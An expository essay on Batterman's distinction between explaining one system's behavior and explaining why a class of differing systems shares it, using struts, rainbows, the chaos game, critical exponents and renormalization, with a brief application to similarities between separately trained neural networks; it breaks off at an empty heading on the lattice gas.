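# Explaining why a class of systems shares a behavior and explaining why one system behaves as it does

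## One pattern, two questions

A pattern that recurs across many different systems raises two questions. One is why a particular system shows the pattern, and the other is why systems that differ in their details all show it. Robert Batterman, a philosopher of physics, drew this distinction in a series of papers and in his book *The Devil in the Details* (2002). He argued that answering the first question does not, in general, answer the second, and philosophers have disputed ever since what this means for explanation in physics. Both questions also arise for artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, because separately trained networks often turn out alike.

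A strut makes a simple first case. It is a slender bar that carries a load along its length. Under a light load it stays straight. At a certain critical load it becomes unstable and bows out sideways, which engineers call buckling. For a strut whose ends can rotate but cannot move sideways, Princeton University's *Euler Buckling* gives a formula for the critical load P, which bears the name of the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler:

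P = π²EI / L²

E is the stiffness of the material, I depends on the shape and size of the cross-section, and L is the length. A steel rod one metre long and one centimetre thick should buckle at about 970 newtons, roughly the weight of a hundred kilograms. An aluminium rod of the same size is about a third as stiff, so it should buckle at about a third of that load.

Suppose a strut in a scaffold has buckled. A good explanation of why it buckled might mention the length of the bar, the pallet of bricks that a crane set down above it, and perhaps a small dent that decided which way it bowed. The crane and the dent are irrelevant to why struts in general buckle when they reach a critical load. Answering that question means explaining why bars of steel, aluminium and wood, whose atoms are arranged very differently, all stay straight and then give way, and why stiffness, cross-section and length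 are enough to fix the load at which they do so. The example comes from a 2002 article by Batterman. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, a defence of Batterman's views, attributes the difference between the two questions to what the questioner takes the phenomenon to be, either the causal details of one event or the general fact that struts buckle at some critical load.

Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, uses rainbows for the same purpose. (RG stands for the renormalization group, a mathematical technique for discarding small-scale detail in steps.) One question is why a particular rainbow has the spacings and intensities it does. The answer might have to include the sizes and shapes of the drops in that shower. Another question is how rainbows in different showers can have the same spacings and intensities although the drops differ. Batterman thinks it arguable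 that no answer to the first question can answer the second, and that even combining the answers for every rainbow would not answer it.

Rainbows show how different the two answers can be. Light enters a drop, reflects off the back and comes out, and the Perimeter Institute's *PI kids are asking* gives the angle between the incoming and outgoing light as about 42 degrees. For a round drop much larger than a wavelength of light, that angle depends on how strongly water bends light and not on the drop's radius. An explanation of the shared angle therefore includes drop size only as something that makes no difference, though drop size may well belong in an explanation of this evening's rainbow.

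Batterman's description of the pattern slightly overstates how alike rainbows are, though. Scientific American points out that real bows vary in brightness along their length and sometimes split near the top, and a thorough description of them remains elusive. All rainbows share only part of their appearance. This matters because anyone who asks why many systems behave alike presupposes that they are alike in the respect the questioner has in mind.

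In *The Devil in the Details*, Batterman labels the two questions *type (i)* and *type (ii)* why-questions. A type (i) question is about why a given instance of a pattern occurred, and a type (ii) question is about why patterns of that kind can be expected in general. These labels are easy to confuse, so this report uses *single-case question* for type (i) (why does this particular system show the behavior?) and *class question* for type (ii) (why do systems that differ in their details all show the behavior?).

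In a review of *The Devil in the Details*, Hooker complained that Batterman's phrase about explaining an "instance" of universality could mean two things. For example, a pendulum's frequency at small swings depends only on its length and on gravity, whatever the bob is made of. An "instance" could be the detailed motion of the pendulum in one hallway clock, or the law that all such pendulums obey, which is one example of universal behavior among many. Hooker took Batterman to mean the law, since the other reading would contradict the rest of the passage. Explaining the clock's motion answers a single-case question, while explaining why the law holds for brass and wooden bobs alike answers a class question.

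### What a why-question leaves unsaid

Philosophers call what is to be explained the *explanandum* and whatever explains it the *explanans*. The terms are associated with a model of explanation that Carl Hempel made standard in the twentieth century. Cohnitz's *Explanations are like salted peanuts* describes an explanation on this model as a sound argument, with the explanandum as its conclusion and the explanans as its premises. At least one premise must be a law that the argument needs.

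In the scaffold case, the premises are Euler's formula, the strut's stiffness, cross-section and length, and the fact that the load exceeded the value the formula gives. The conclusion is that the strut buckled. In the class question, the premise that struts of all sorts obey Euler's formula becomes (more or less) the conclusion, and it has to be reached from other premises. Neither question is a defective version of the other, because an explanandum can be a particular event or a repeatable pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* counts both among the things that theories of explanation are about.

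Even when it is settled what is to be explained, a why-question can remain open, because it often contains a hidden "rather than". The philosopher David Lewis separated plain why-questions from contrastive ones on this ground in *Causal Explanation*. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* gives the example of a vervet monkey that hears another vervet's alarm call and climbs a tree. If we ask why it climbed the tree rather than run under the brush, the answer is that the call was for a snake and not for an eagle. If we ask why it moved at all, when last time it stayed still, the answer is that this time the caller was an adult, and last time it was a youngster whose alarms the others did not yet trust. Both questions are about the same event with the same chain of causes, but each contrast makes a different cause in that chain the right one to cite.

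The same kinds of questions apply to the strut. It buckled rather than staying straight because the load was above the critical value. It buckled rather than its neighbor under the same load because it was longer. It buckled to the left rather than to the right because of the dent. These explanations all answer single-case questions, and someone could ask many more of them without addressing the class question. That question involves a different kind of contrast, between struts all behaving in this one way and each material behaving in its own way.

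Alexander Franklin, another philosopher of physics, makes the difference more exact in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality* (2018). He uses a theory on which explaining something means saying how it would have changed if other things had been different. To explain why a single system shows a behavior, he looks for the features without which it would no longer do so. To explain why a class shares the behavior, he looks for the changes after which the behavior would no longer be *common*. The results can differ, because a change that altered every member in the same way would leave the behavior as common as before but would change the answer to every question about a single system.

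Philosophers disagree about how much this distinction matters. Batterman holds that several critics of his account of universality go wrong because they mistake what it is meant to explain. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman's views and argues that Lange, a philosopher of science, made the same mistake by treating an explanation of a pattern as an explanation of one target system. Critics can accept the distinction without accepting that diagnosis.

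### Fluids and magnets

The standard example in this literature comes from fluids. Water in a closed vessel can exist as liquid and vapor side by side, but only below a certain temperature and pressure. When water reaches that temperature, 647 kelvin, and that pressure, the difference between liquid and vapor disappears. Physicists call this the *critical point*. Carbon dioxide's critical point is at about 304 kelvin.

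Physicists describe what happens near the critical point using an *order parameter*, a quantity that is zero on one side of the transition and nonzero on the other. For a fluid, it is the difference in density between liquid and vapor, which shrinks to zero as the fluid warms to its critical temperature. For a magnet, it is the net magnetization. Iron loses its spontaneous magnetization when it gets hot enough and regains it on cooling, when the magnetic moments of its atoms (their "spins") line up again.

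Write T for the temperature, T_c for the critical temperature, and t = |T − T_c| / T_c for the distance between them as a fraction of T_c. Just below the critical temperature, the order parameter Ψ follows a power law:

Ψ ∝ t^β

The number β, a *critical exponent*, determines how steeply the order parameter falls as the system nears its critical point. When β is about 0.33, a fluid that comes a thousand times closer to its critical temperature loses about 90 per cent of the density difference between its liquid and its vapor. It would lose about 97 per cent if β were 1/2, the value given by an older approximation called mean field theory.

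Different fluids have the same exponent β, and so do magnets. Batterman reproduces a graph that E. A. Guggenheim published in 1945, in which the measurements for eight fluids fall on one curve when each temperature and density is divided by its critical value. A lecture handout from the University of Pittsburgh (2020) gives β as about 0.33 for the order parameters of both fluids and magnets. The older figures in Batterman's paper, from 1971 data, differ slightly, with 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon and 0.315 for the three-dimensional Ising model, a simplified magnet in which each spin on a grid can point only up or down.

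Franklin groups only uniaxial magnets, whose spins line up along a single axis, with the fluids. The number of dimensions also matters, since the two-dimensional Ising model has an exponent of 1/8. In 1971 the physicist Leo Kadanoff proposed that all such transitions fall into a small number of classes according to the dimension of the system and the symmetry of its ordered state, and that within a class only the names of the variables change. Physicists call this agreement among systems with different small-scale make-up *universality*.

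Both of Batterman's questions apply to the exponent β. One can ask why carbon dioxide has a β of about 0.33, and a physicist could, in principle, try to derive the number from the forces between carbon dioxide molecules. One can also ask why carbon dioxide, xenon and a uniaxial magnet all have this value, even though the fluids consist of moving molecules and the magnet of atoms in a crystal. *Why is there Universal Macro Behavior* is about this second question, which concerns the class. Batterman and Rice (2014) also address it in *Minimal Model Explanations*, and they answer that the details distinguishing the systems are irrelevant to the large-scale behavior. Water and carbon dioxide have different critical temperatures, so there is no shared value for a class question to be about, and one can only ask why water's is 647 kelvin.

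### Trained networks

A neural network is a long formula that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into one. The *architecture* is the fixed sequence of simple operations the formula performs. The *weights* are the adjustable numbers in the formula. The *training data* are the examples the network learns from, and the *loss* is a single number that measures how wrong its outputs are on those examples. A learning rule changes the weights, usually by repeatedly finding the direction of change that would lower the loss fastest and taking a small step in that direction. A *loss curve* plots the loss against the amount of training.

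Training a neural network starts from random weights. The *seed* is the number that determines the random choices in a training run, including the initial weights and the order of the examples. Two runs with the same architecture and data but different seeds start from different weights and usually end with different ones. Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. The pattern of activations that encodes an input is the network's *representation* of that input.

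A network with two weights is enough to show how these two questions differ. The network multiplies its input by a weight *a* to produce one internal activation, then multiplies that activation by a weight *b* to produce its output. It is trained on a single example, in which the input 1 should produce the output 2. The loss is the squared error, (ab − 2)², so any pair of weights whose product is 2 gives zero loss.

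One run starts at a = 2 and b = 0.5, where the output is 1 and the loss is 1. One step of the learning rule, with a step size of 0.1, moves the weights to 2.1 and 0.9, and the loss drops to about 0.01. After a few more steps, the weights settle near 2.12 and 0.94. Another run starts with the values swapped, at a = 0.5 and b = 2. Its weights follow the same path with a and b swapped, and settle near 0.94 and 2.12. The two runs have identical loss curves but different weights and representations, since the input 1 produces an internal activation of 2.12 in one network and 0.94 in the other.

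The question of why the first run ended with *a* near 2.12 is about a single case. It ended there because it began with *a* at 2 and the rule moved it only a short way. Asking why both runs traced the same loss curve is a class question, for a class of two. Swapping the two weights leaves the output unchanged, so the difference between the starting points could not affect the loss at any step. In networks with billions of weights, the agreement between runs is rarely exact, and the reason for it is rarely so easy to find.

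Researchers who find similarities between separately trained networks often call them "universality" too. Simon and colleagues list universal behaviors as one of five lines of evidence that a theory of deep learning is emerging. They compare models' shared representations and *inductive biases* (a learning method's tendencies to favor some solutions over others) with critical phenomena in physics. They value such behaviors as a guide to which phenomena need explaining. Used this way, "universality" names a pattern that still has to be explained.

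A pattern shared by several systems can prompt two different questions. Suppose that ten image classifiers, trained from ten seeds, all develop an internal unit that responds to curves. One researcher might take a single classifier and trace how the unit formed during training and what it contributes to the output. Another might ask why all ten developed such a unit despite their different starting points. Both could publish under the heading of universality, so that label doesn't settle which question they are answering. The second question also depends on which differences the researcher has in mind, since ten networks that differ only in their seeds are a much narrower class than ten that also differ in architecture and training data.

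## Whether explaining every case explains the pattern

Batterman was arguing against the philosopher Peter Railton when he claimed that answers to single-case questions do not add up to an answer to a class question. Railton held that the complete explanation of an event is a full account of how it came about, and that every explanation people actually give is a partial description of that account. If Railton was right, someone who had the complete history of every strut that ever buckled would seem to have nothing left to learn about buckling.

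### Railton's ideal explanatory text

Railton started from Hempel's model, but he thought that a sound argument from laws could still explain very little. In *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (1978), he pointed out that anyone who knows that bad weather follows a falling barometer can deduce that bad weather is coming without learning why. Adding that the barometer falls when air pressure does brings in a cause but leaves out how a drop in pressure makes the weather worse. Railton wanted explanations to describe that mechanism too.

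Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, called the complete explanation of an event its *ideal explanatory text*. This text covers the whole network of causes that led to the event, the laws that connect each cause to the next, and the derivation of those laws from deeper theory. It covers every level of description, so the text for a roll of a die would include the hand, the table and the atoms in both. If time is infinitely divisible, the text is infinitely long. Railton thought scientists aim to be able to fill in whatever part of the text someone asks about, rather than to write it all, and that chemists, geologists and cosmologists divide the work among themselves.

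On this account, an ordinary explanation succeeds by giving information about the ideal text. If a Geiger counter clicks because a nearby rock contains uranium, mentioning the uranium identifies one important element of the text but leaves out how uranium decays and how the counter works. The more uncertainty about the text a statement removes, the more explanatory it is. Cohnitz, who defends Railton, takes this to mean that the better of two rival explanations is the one that contains more information about the ideal text. Batterman offered his examples as cases where that is false.

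Railton also restricted the use of probabilities in explanations. To explain why a uranium nucleus decayed during a certain interval, he would derive from quantum theory the probability that it would decay then, and add that it did. The probability belongs in the explanation because, on the usual interpretation of the theory, nothing further determines whether the nucleus decays. Most everyday probabilities are different. Railton's example is glandular fever, in which he takes 99 per cent of patients to develop swollen lymph glands. If some unknown condition of the patient determined the outcome in every case, "99 per cent" would only be the frequency of swelling. It would not be a law and could not serve as one in an explanation.

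### The chaos game

In a 1992 paper, Batterman used a drawing game to argue that ideal texts leave something out. Under the rules, which Cohnitz quotes, a player marks the three corners of a triangle, numbers them 1, 2 and 3, and chooses a starting point. The player then rolls a three-sided die and puts a dot halfway between the starting point and the corner whose number came up. After each further roll, the player puts a new dot halfway between the last dot and the corner rolled.

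Suppose corner 1 is at (0, 0), corner 2 at (1, 0) and corner 3 at (0, 1), and play starts at (0.4, 0.4). A roll of 3 puts the first dot at (0.2, 0.7). Rolls of 2, 2 and 1 then put dots at (0.6, 0.35), (0.8, 0.175) and (0.4, 0.0875). Four dots show no pattern, but several thousand fill in a figure called the Sierpinski triangle.

To construct the figure directly, take a solid triangle and join the midpoints of its sides, which divides it into four smaller triangles. Cut out the middle one. Do the same to each of the three that remain, and so on forever. The result consists of three copies of itself, each half as wide as the whole. This gives it an unusual dimension. A line consists of two half-size copies of itself, and 2 is 2¹. A square consists of four, and 4 is 2². For the Sierpinski triangle the number of copies is three, so its dimension D has to satisfy 2^D = 3:

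D = ln 3 / ln 2 ≈ 1.585

People who start from different points and roll different numbers get the same figure, with the same dimension. Batterman asked why sequences of rolls normally produce it. An ideal text for one play would trace how the die left the player's hand, how it bounced, and why it landed on 3, and would do the same for each of the thousands of later rolls. With the rules of the game added, it would explain why this sheet of paper has a Sierpinski triangle on it. Another text would explain the triangle on another sheet. Batterman complained that nobody could learn from any of these texts, or from many of them together, why plays in general produce the triangle.

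The question arises because some sequences of rolls do not give the pattern. If the die lands on 2 every time, the dots approach corner 2. If it repeats 1, 2, 3 forever, they settle into a loop of three points. Railton's restriction prevents us from dismissing such sequences as too improbable to matter. In classical physics, the details of a throw determine how the die lands, so the chance of a 2 on any throw is either 1 or 0, and no probability of 1/3 appears in the ideal text.

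Batterman admitted that the game is "unphysical" and used it only as an illustration, but he thought many explanations in physics have the same structure. They assume that starting conditions are spread out in a certain way and prove that after many steps, or a long enough time, the same large-scale result will almost always appear.

### An explanation that covers every play

In the chaos game, the dots end up on the Sierpinski triangle and spread all over it, but these two facts have different explanations.

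Let *p* be the latest dot, *s* the point of the Sierpinski triangle nearest to it, and *v* the corner that comes up next. The rule moves *p* to the midpoint between *p* and *v*. Now imagine moving *s* halfway to *v* as well. It lands on the Sierpinski triangle again, because moving the whole figure halfway towards one of its corners produces exactly the half-size copy that sits in that corner. The distance between the two new points is

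|(p + v)/2 − (s + v)/2| = |p − s| / 2

The new dot is therefore at most half as far from the triangle as the old one was. The right-hand side doesn't contain the corner *v*, so this holds whatever the die shows. After ten steps, the distance is at most 1/1024 of the starting distance. In the play above, the starting point is 0.1 from the triangle, and the four dots are 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and 0.00625 from it. If the triangle were ten centimetres wide, the starting point would be a centimetre off and the tenth dot less than a hundredth of a millimetre off, which is too small to show in pencil.

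This argument applies even to a die that always lands on 2, since corner 2 is part of the Sierpinski triangle. The argument explains why the dots go nowhere else, but not why they reach every part of the triangle, which depends on the rolls.

Suppose play starts somewhere inside the large triangle. After a roll of 2, the dot must be in the half-size triangle at corner 2. If the roll before that was a 3, it must be in the part of that half-size triangle nearest to corner 3. Each earlier roll narrows the position, so the last five rolls determine which of 3⁵ = 243 small pieces the dot is in, each 1/32 as wide as the whole. The dot will land in any given piece if the right five numbers come up in the right order.

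If the rolls are independent and the die is fair, any block of five rolls has a 1 in 243 chance of putting a dot in a given piece. After 25,000 rolls, which make 5,000 blocks, the chance that a given piece is still empty is about one in a billion, and the chance that at least one of the 243 pieces is empty is less than one in three million. The strong law of large numbers implies that if play went on forever, the share of blocks matching a given string of five rolls would approach 1/243 with probability one. The same reasoning works for strings of any length, so with probability one the dots reach every piece of the triangle, however small. This isn't quite certainty, because a die could land on 2 forever, but all the sequences that leave a piece empty have a combined probability of zero.

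The die doesn't have to be fair. A loaded die would darken some parts of the figure faster than others, but it would still fill in all of it as long as the rolls were independent and each number had a fixed chance above zero. But if the die could never show a 3, the dots would close in on the side between corners 1 and 2, and the players would all get a line. So the argument shows which facts about the die affect the pattern, as well as many that don't.

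It also matters that the probability is so high. Railton thought that the size of a probability had nothing to do with how well it explains a chance event. If a weedkiller leaves each plant with a 5 per cent chance of surviving the day and one plant survives, he would explain its survival by citing the 5 per cent and adding that the plant happened to survive. That may be a good answer to the single-case question. But if only 5 per cent of plays produced a Sierpinski triangle, no one could cite that figure to explain why plays *in general* produce one. Strevens, in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*, argues from past and present practice in statistical physics that the size of a probability can affect the quality of an explanation, and it plainly does when the question is about what normally happens in a class.

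### Cohnitz's objection

Cohnitz pointed out that Batterman's model of explanation, as Batterman wrote it out, explains the behavior of only a single system. In Cohnitz's reconstruction, the explainer shows that a system *e* has a certain statistical property (in the chaos game, that its rolls are independent). A theorem guarantees that anything with this property will develop the pattern with probability one, so the explainer infers that *e* will develop it. Batterman had asked about plays in general, but because *e* is a single play, he ended up with a shorter explanation of one triangle, which an ideal text could have explained anyway.

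Cohnitz then repairs the model. He drops the inference about *e* and has the explainer show that all systems of its type have the statistical property, so that the conclusion is a generalization about all plays. He grants that nobody could reach this generalization by connecting explanations of single rolls, but he denies that this is a problem for Railton, because the models Batterman criticized are models for explaining particular facts. Hempel had a separate model for explaining statistical regularities. In *Statistical explanation*, Niiniluoto (1982) describes the tradition Hempel founded as one in which explaining a regularity means bringing it under a more comprehensive one.

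The halving argument fits that description well. It treats a fact about the chaos game as an instance of a general fact about midpoints, and its conclusion covers every play, so Cohnitz's complaint about *e* does not apply to it. The complaint is correct about the model as Batterman wrote it, but the fault is easy to fix, and Batterman's question then has an answer.

A difficulty remains for Cohnitz, since the repaired conclusion contains a probability and the dice are deterministic. He considers three ways to understand the conclusion. If it is about real chances in the dice, it is false and needs no explanation. If it reports how often plays have given triangles, the ideal texts for those plays together explain it. If it is shorthand for a more complicated law without probabilities, it follows from other laws without probabilities, and anyone who fully understood the mechanism would know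 them all.

Cohnitz does not provide such a law, but the chaos game does. The halving argument doesn't use probability, and the result about filling the triangle can also be stated without it: if every finite string of 1s, 2s and 3s turns up somewhere in the rolls, the dots reach every piece of the figure. This is true however dice work, but it doesn't explain why real dice produce such sequences. The law of large numbers doesn't explain this either, because it assumes that the rolls are independent and that each number has a given chance. The laws of motion are not enough, because the outcome also depends on how people happen to throw.

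Railton met the same difficulty with gases. A gas in a sealed box almost always settles into equilibrium, with even temperature and pressure throughout. Physicists can show, under certain assumptions, that nearly any initial arrangement of the molecules would lead to equilibrium. Railton counted this as information about the ideal text, much as it would be informative to learn that a world war would have broken out even if no bomb had exploded in Sarajevo. But he conceded that classical physics doesn't explain why gases start in ordinary arrangements rather than in the rare ones that behave strangely, which he thought was ultimately a brute fact.

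According to Cohnitz, Batterman doubted that results of this kind reveal anything about the causal process, and thought they were about how initial conditions are distributed. In the chaos game, Cohnitz and Batterman are each right about half of the pattern. The midpoint rule, which is part of the process in every play, makes the dots approach the triangle however the rolls are distributed. The dots fill the triangle because the rolls are well mixed.

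Railton's theory can accommodate all this, since he allowed that an ideal text could explain a general fact. Each play would then have its own text, and the generalization that plays give triangles would have another. This answers Batterman's counterexample, but it also concedes much of what Batterman was arguing for, because no one could assemble the text for the generalization from the texts for the plays.

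### Coincidences and untried cases

Cohnitz's suggestion that the separate texts jointly explain a frequency is the best case for thinking that explaining every instance is enough. Suppose a hundred people play the game and all of them get a Sierpinski triangle. The first player got one, the second got one, and so on up to the hundredth. Someone who has explained each of these hundred facts seems to have explained their conjunction.

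Clarke gives a less artificial example in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*. An epidemiologist wants to know why over a million people in some society carried the herpes virus in 1990. She traces every infection individually, finding, for instance, that Patrick caught it from Caitlin, who caught it from Alex, who caught it from Vinesh. Together, these chains of infection were sufficient for there to be a million carriers. Clarke assumes for the sake of illustration that this is a correct explanation. He notes that some philosophers, including Hilary Putnam and Alan Garfinkel, would say she has explained only the parts of the phenomenon, and that several others reject that view as too sceptical.

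The sceptics do seem to ask too much. If what needs explaining is just the conjunction, the million chains explain all of it. But Clarke also describes a second epidemiologist, who points out that condoms are hard to get and frowned upon, and that the network of sexual relationships has a particular large-scale structure. She has an equation that predicts each year's number of carriers from the previous year's, so she can work out how many there would have been if attitudes to condoms had been different. The first epidemiologist's generalization, which is about the risk to one person from one infected partner, does not provide that number.

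A list of separate explanations also fails to show whether an agreement is a coincidence. Five friends might each play the chaos game once, all get a Sierpinski triangle, and all happen to roll a 2 first. With fair dice, the chance of five 2s is 1 in 243. Each player's ideal text explains how the die came to land on 2 as thoroughly as it explains the triangle. Only the shared first roll is a coincidence, but the five texts don't reveal this because they explain both agreements in the same way, one player at a time.

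A defender of ideal texts could rightly point out that all five contain the midpoint rule, and that a clever reader could work out from the rule that the triangle was no accident. To do so, the reader would have to set aside the actual rolls and prove something about all possible rolls, which is the halving argument again. No similar proof exists for the shared first roll. If one friend had thrown the die slightly harder, her first number could easily have been a 3, and her drawing would have looked the same.

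The difference matters for a sixth friend who has not played yet, because the list contains nothing about her. If she extrapolated from the other five, she would have as much reason to expect an opening 2 as to expect a triangle. Even a list of every play that anyone will ever make would leave out the plays that nobody makes. The argument from the midpoint rule covers those too, since it holds for any starting point. If she began a metre away from the triangle, her tenth dot would still land within a millimetre of it.

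## Explaining a shared behavior by showing which differences do not matter

The die drops out of the halving argument after one line of algebra, but differences between physical systems rarely do so that quickly. Physicists use the renormalization group to describe each system at coarser and coarser scales, and try to show that the differences shrink with every step.

The procedure starts with a space of possible systems, in which each point is a complete description of one system, real or imaginary. A map then turns every description into a coarser one by averaging over the finest details (coarse-graining) and then changing the units so that one can compare the result with the original (rescaling). Repeating the map moves each system along a path through the space. The map leaves a few descriptions, called *fixed points*, unchanged. In *Universality as Presupposed and Recovered Simplicity*,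 Morita writes this condition as R(x*) = x*, where R is the map and x* is the fixed point. Near a fixed point, some differences grow with each step and others shrink. All the systems whose paths lead to the same fixed point form a *universality class*. Their initial differences have disappeared from the coarse descriptions, so they behave alike at large scales.

### Adding random numbers

We can work through the whole procedure for sums of random numbers, because they are simple. Suppose one machine prints the waiting times between clicks of a Geiger counter. These follow an *exponential* distribution, in which short waits are common, long ones are rare, and there is no upper limit. A second machine prints numbers from a *uniform* distribution, in which all values in a fixed range are equally likely. Even if we subtract each machine's mean from its numbers and choose units in which the standard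 deviation is 1, the two histograms look very different. The exponential one falls steeply and has a long tail to the right, while the uniform one is flat.

The points of the space are now probability distributions. The map takes two independent draws from a distribution, adds them, and divides by √2:

X → (X₁ + X₂) / √2

Adding two draws is the coarse-graining step, because the pair can't be recovered from the sum. Dividing by √2 is the rescaling step. The sum of two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw, so its standard deviation is √2 times as large, and the division brings it back to 1. Ten steps amount to adding 1,024 draws and dividing the sum by 32.

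The *cumulants* of a distribution, written κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, show what happens to its shape. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth how heavy its tails are compared with those of a bell curve. Their exact definition is that they are the coefficients in the expansion

ln E[e^(sX)] = κ₁s + κ₂s²/2! + κ₃s³/3! + …

where E stands for the average. For independent quantities, the average of a product is the product of the averages, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The cumulants of two independent draws therefore add. Dividing X by a number *c* divides κₙ by *c*ⁿ. One step of the map thus doubles κₙ and then divides it by (√2)ⁿ:

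κₙ → 2^(1 − n/2) κₙ

Each step multiplies the mean by 1.41 and leaves the variance unchanged. It multiplies the third cumulant, κ₃, by 0.71 and the fourth, κ₄, by 0.5, and higher cumulants shrink even faster. When the variance is 1, κ₃ is the *skewness* and κ₄ is the *excess kurtosis*. The exponential distribution starts with a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6. The uniform distribution is symmetric, so its skewness stays at 0, and its excess kurtosis starts at −1.2.

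| Steps | Draws added | Exponential: skewness | Exponential: excess kurtosis | Uniform: excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.075 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.25 | 0.094 | −0.019 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.125 | 0.023 | −0.005 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0625 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

The machines' chances of printing an unusually large number also converge. At the start, the exponential machine has a 5 per cent chance of printing a number more than two standard deviations above the mean, while the uniform machine cannot print one. After ten steps, the chances are about 2.4 and 2.3 per cent.

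At a fixed point, every cumulant from the third onwards must be zero, because each step shrinks these cumulants and only zero is unchanged by shrinking. With a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the only distribution left is the bell curve, or normal distribution, for which the chance of a value above 2 is 2.3 per cent. Statisticians call this result the central limit theorem.

This answers a class question. Once the means and variances agree, Geiger clicks and evenly spread numbers differ only in their third and later cumulants, and the map shrinks all of them. The factor 2^(1 − n/2) doesn't depend on either machine, so the calculation also covers any other machine whose cumulants are all finite. Some distributions have a finite variance but tails heavy enough to make the later cumulants infinite. Their sums also approach the bell curve, but the proof needs other methods.

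### Where the class ends

Suppose we don't subtract the mean from the Geiger counter's waiting times, so the exponential distribution starts with a mean of 1. After ten steps the mean is 32, while the standard deviation is still 1. Even a starting mean of 0.01 grows to 0.32 in ten steps and to about 10 in twenty, so a distribution reaches the fixed point only if its mean is exactly zero.

Physicists call a quantity *relevant* if it grows under the map, *irrelevant* if it shrinks, and *marginal* if it does neither. The mean is relevant, the skewness is irrelevant and the variance is marginal, which is why each machine needed its own choice of units beforehand. A quantity that is irrelevant in this technical sense can still matter a great deal to someone who takes only a few steps. For example, if an insurer adds up four independent claims drawn from an exponential distribution, the total still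 has a skewness of 1.

Some distributions never reach the bell curve, even when centered perfectly. Suppose a lamp stands one metre from an endless straight wall and points towards it at a random angle. Half the time the spot of light lands within a metre of the point directly opposite the lamp, but occasionally the lamp points almost along the wall and the spot lands kilometres away. The position of the spot follows a *Cauchy* distribution, whose variance is infinite. Adding two independent positions doubles the spread, so dividing the sum by √2 still leaves the distribution √2 times as wide as before. After ten such steps it is 32 times as wide as it was at the start.

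If we divide by 2 instead, each step leaves the Cauchy distribution unchanged, so it is a fixed point of this new map. Other distributions with tails of the same weight on both sides approach it. The average of 1,024 spots therefore estimates the point opposite the lamp no more accurately than a single spot does, whereas averaging 1,024 Geiger waits reduces the error by a factor of 32.

Independence also matters. If the second draw were always a copy of the first, the map would only stretch the distribution by √2, and an exponential distribution would stay exponential however often the map was applied. Weak dependence between draws usually doesn't change the final shape, but total dependence puts a system outside the class. The same calculation therefore shows why skewness doesn't affect the final shape and why infinite variance and copying do.

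### Magnets and fluids

Kadanoff applied this kind of coarse-graining to models of magnets such as the Ising model, a grid of spins that each point up or down. Povich (2016) describes a simple version in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*. The procedure divides the spins into blocks of four and replaces each block with one spin that points the way most of the four did, with ties broken at random. The new grid has a quarter as many spins. The procedure then shrinks this grid until the spacing between spins is what it was before, and repeats.

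The *correlation length* is the distance over which spins tend to point the same way. With two-by-two blocks, the correlation length, measured in grid spacings, halves at each step. A correlation length of 1,024 spacings shrinks to one in ten steps, after which neighboring blocks are almost independent. Halving leaves a length unchanged only if it is zero or infinite. An idealized, endless magnet has an infinite correlation length at its critical temperature, so at exactly that temperature it can approach a fixed point where large-scale structure survives. At any other temperature it eventually moves away from that fixed point. The distance from the critical temperature is therefore a relevant quantity, like the mean of a random variable, and experimenters have to tune it.

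A magnetic field that favors one direction is relevant too. If 60 per cent of independent spins point up, 65 per cent point up after one application of majority rule, 72 per cent after two and 80 per cent after three. The effects of many other details shrink, such as whether spins two sites apart also affect each other. Magnets that differ only in such details approach the same fixed point, and how fast the relevant quantities grow near that point determines the magnets' critical exponents.

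Fluids have no spins, so they require one more step. One can divide a vessel into small cells and call a cell "up" if it is denser than average and "down" if it is less dense. Pressure then has a role similar to the magnetic field's. This makes it plausible that a fluid and a uniaxial magnet could approach the same fixed point, but it is far from a derivation based on the forces between water molecules.

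Franklin thinks the block-spin method has this weakness. Physicists use it to calculate exponents for one representative model of each class, but they do not show that the details distinguishing one member from another are irrelevant. In his view, they assume universality instead of explaining it. He prefers a version developed by Kenneth Wilson and Michael Fisher, which replaces the spins with a smooth field. The value of the field at each place is the local order parameter, so the same field can represent a fluid or a magnet. An expression for the energy contains a few terms that all members of the class share, and there are theoretical reasons to think that the further terms contributed by molecular details shrink. Franklin admits a gap, because nobody can in practice write down the further terms for a given fluid, but he still considers the explanation adequate.

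His complaint also applies to the example of sums. A proof that distributions converge on the bell curve applies to Geiger counters only if their waiting times have a finite variance. Anyone can check that from the formula for the exponential distribution. It is harder to check that xenon belongs in the class physicists assign it to, and they are confident that it does largely because they have measured its exponents. So the renormalization explanation for fluids and magnets has the same structure as the explanation for sums but is less complete.

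Physicists can also show without renormalization that differences do not matter. Morita compares critical phenomena with the ideal gas law, pV = NT, which relates the pressure p, volume V, number of molecules N and temperature T of many different gases. The usual derivation treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. Morita concludes that the law's simplicity is built into the model, whereas physicists using renormalization have to recover simplicity from varied systems.

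That is a fair description of the derivation, but it doesn't explain why different gases share the law. Carbon dioxide molecules attract each other, and a model that leaves out this attraction cannot show that it makes no difference. The size of the correction to the law does show this, because in a thin gas the correction is proportional to the density. At room temperature and atmospheric pressure, it is about half a per cent for carbon dioxide and about 0.02 per cent for nitrogen. The two gases obey the same law when they are thin because the term in which they differ shrinks as the density falls, much as the difference between sums of exponential and uniform draws shrinks as the number of draws grows.

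### The lattice gas

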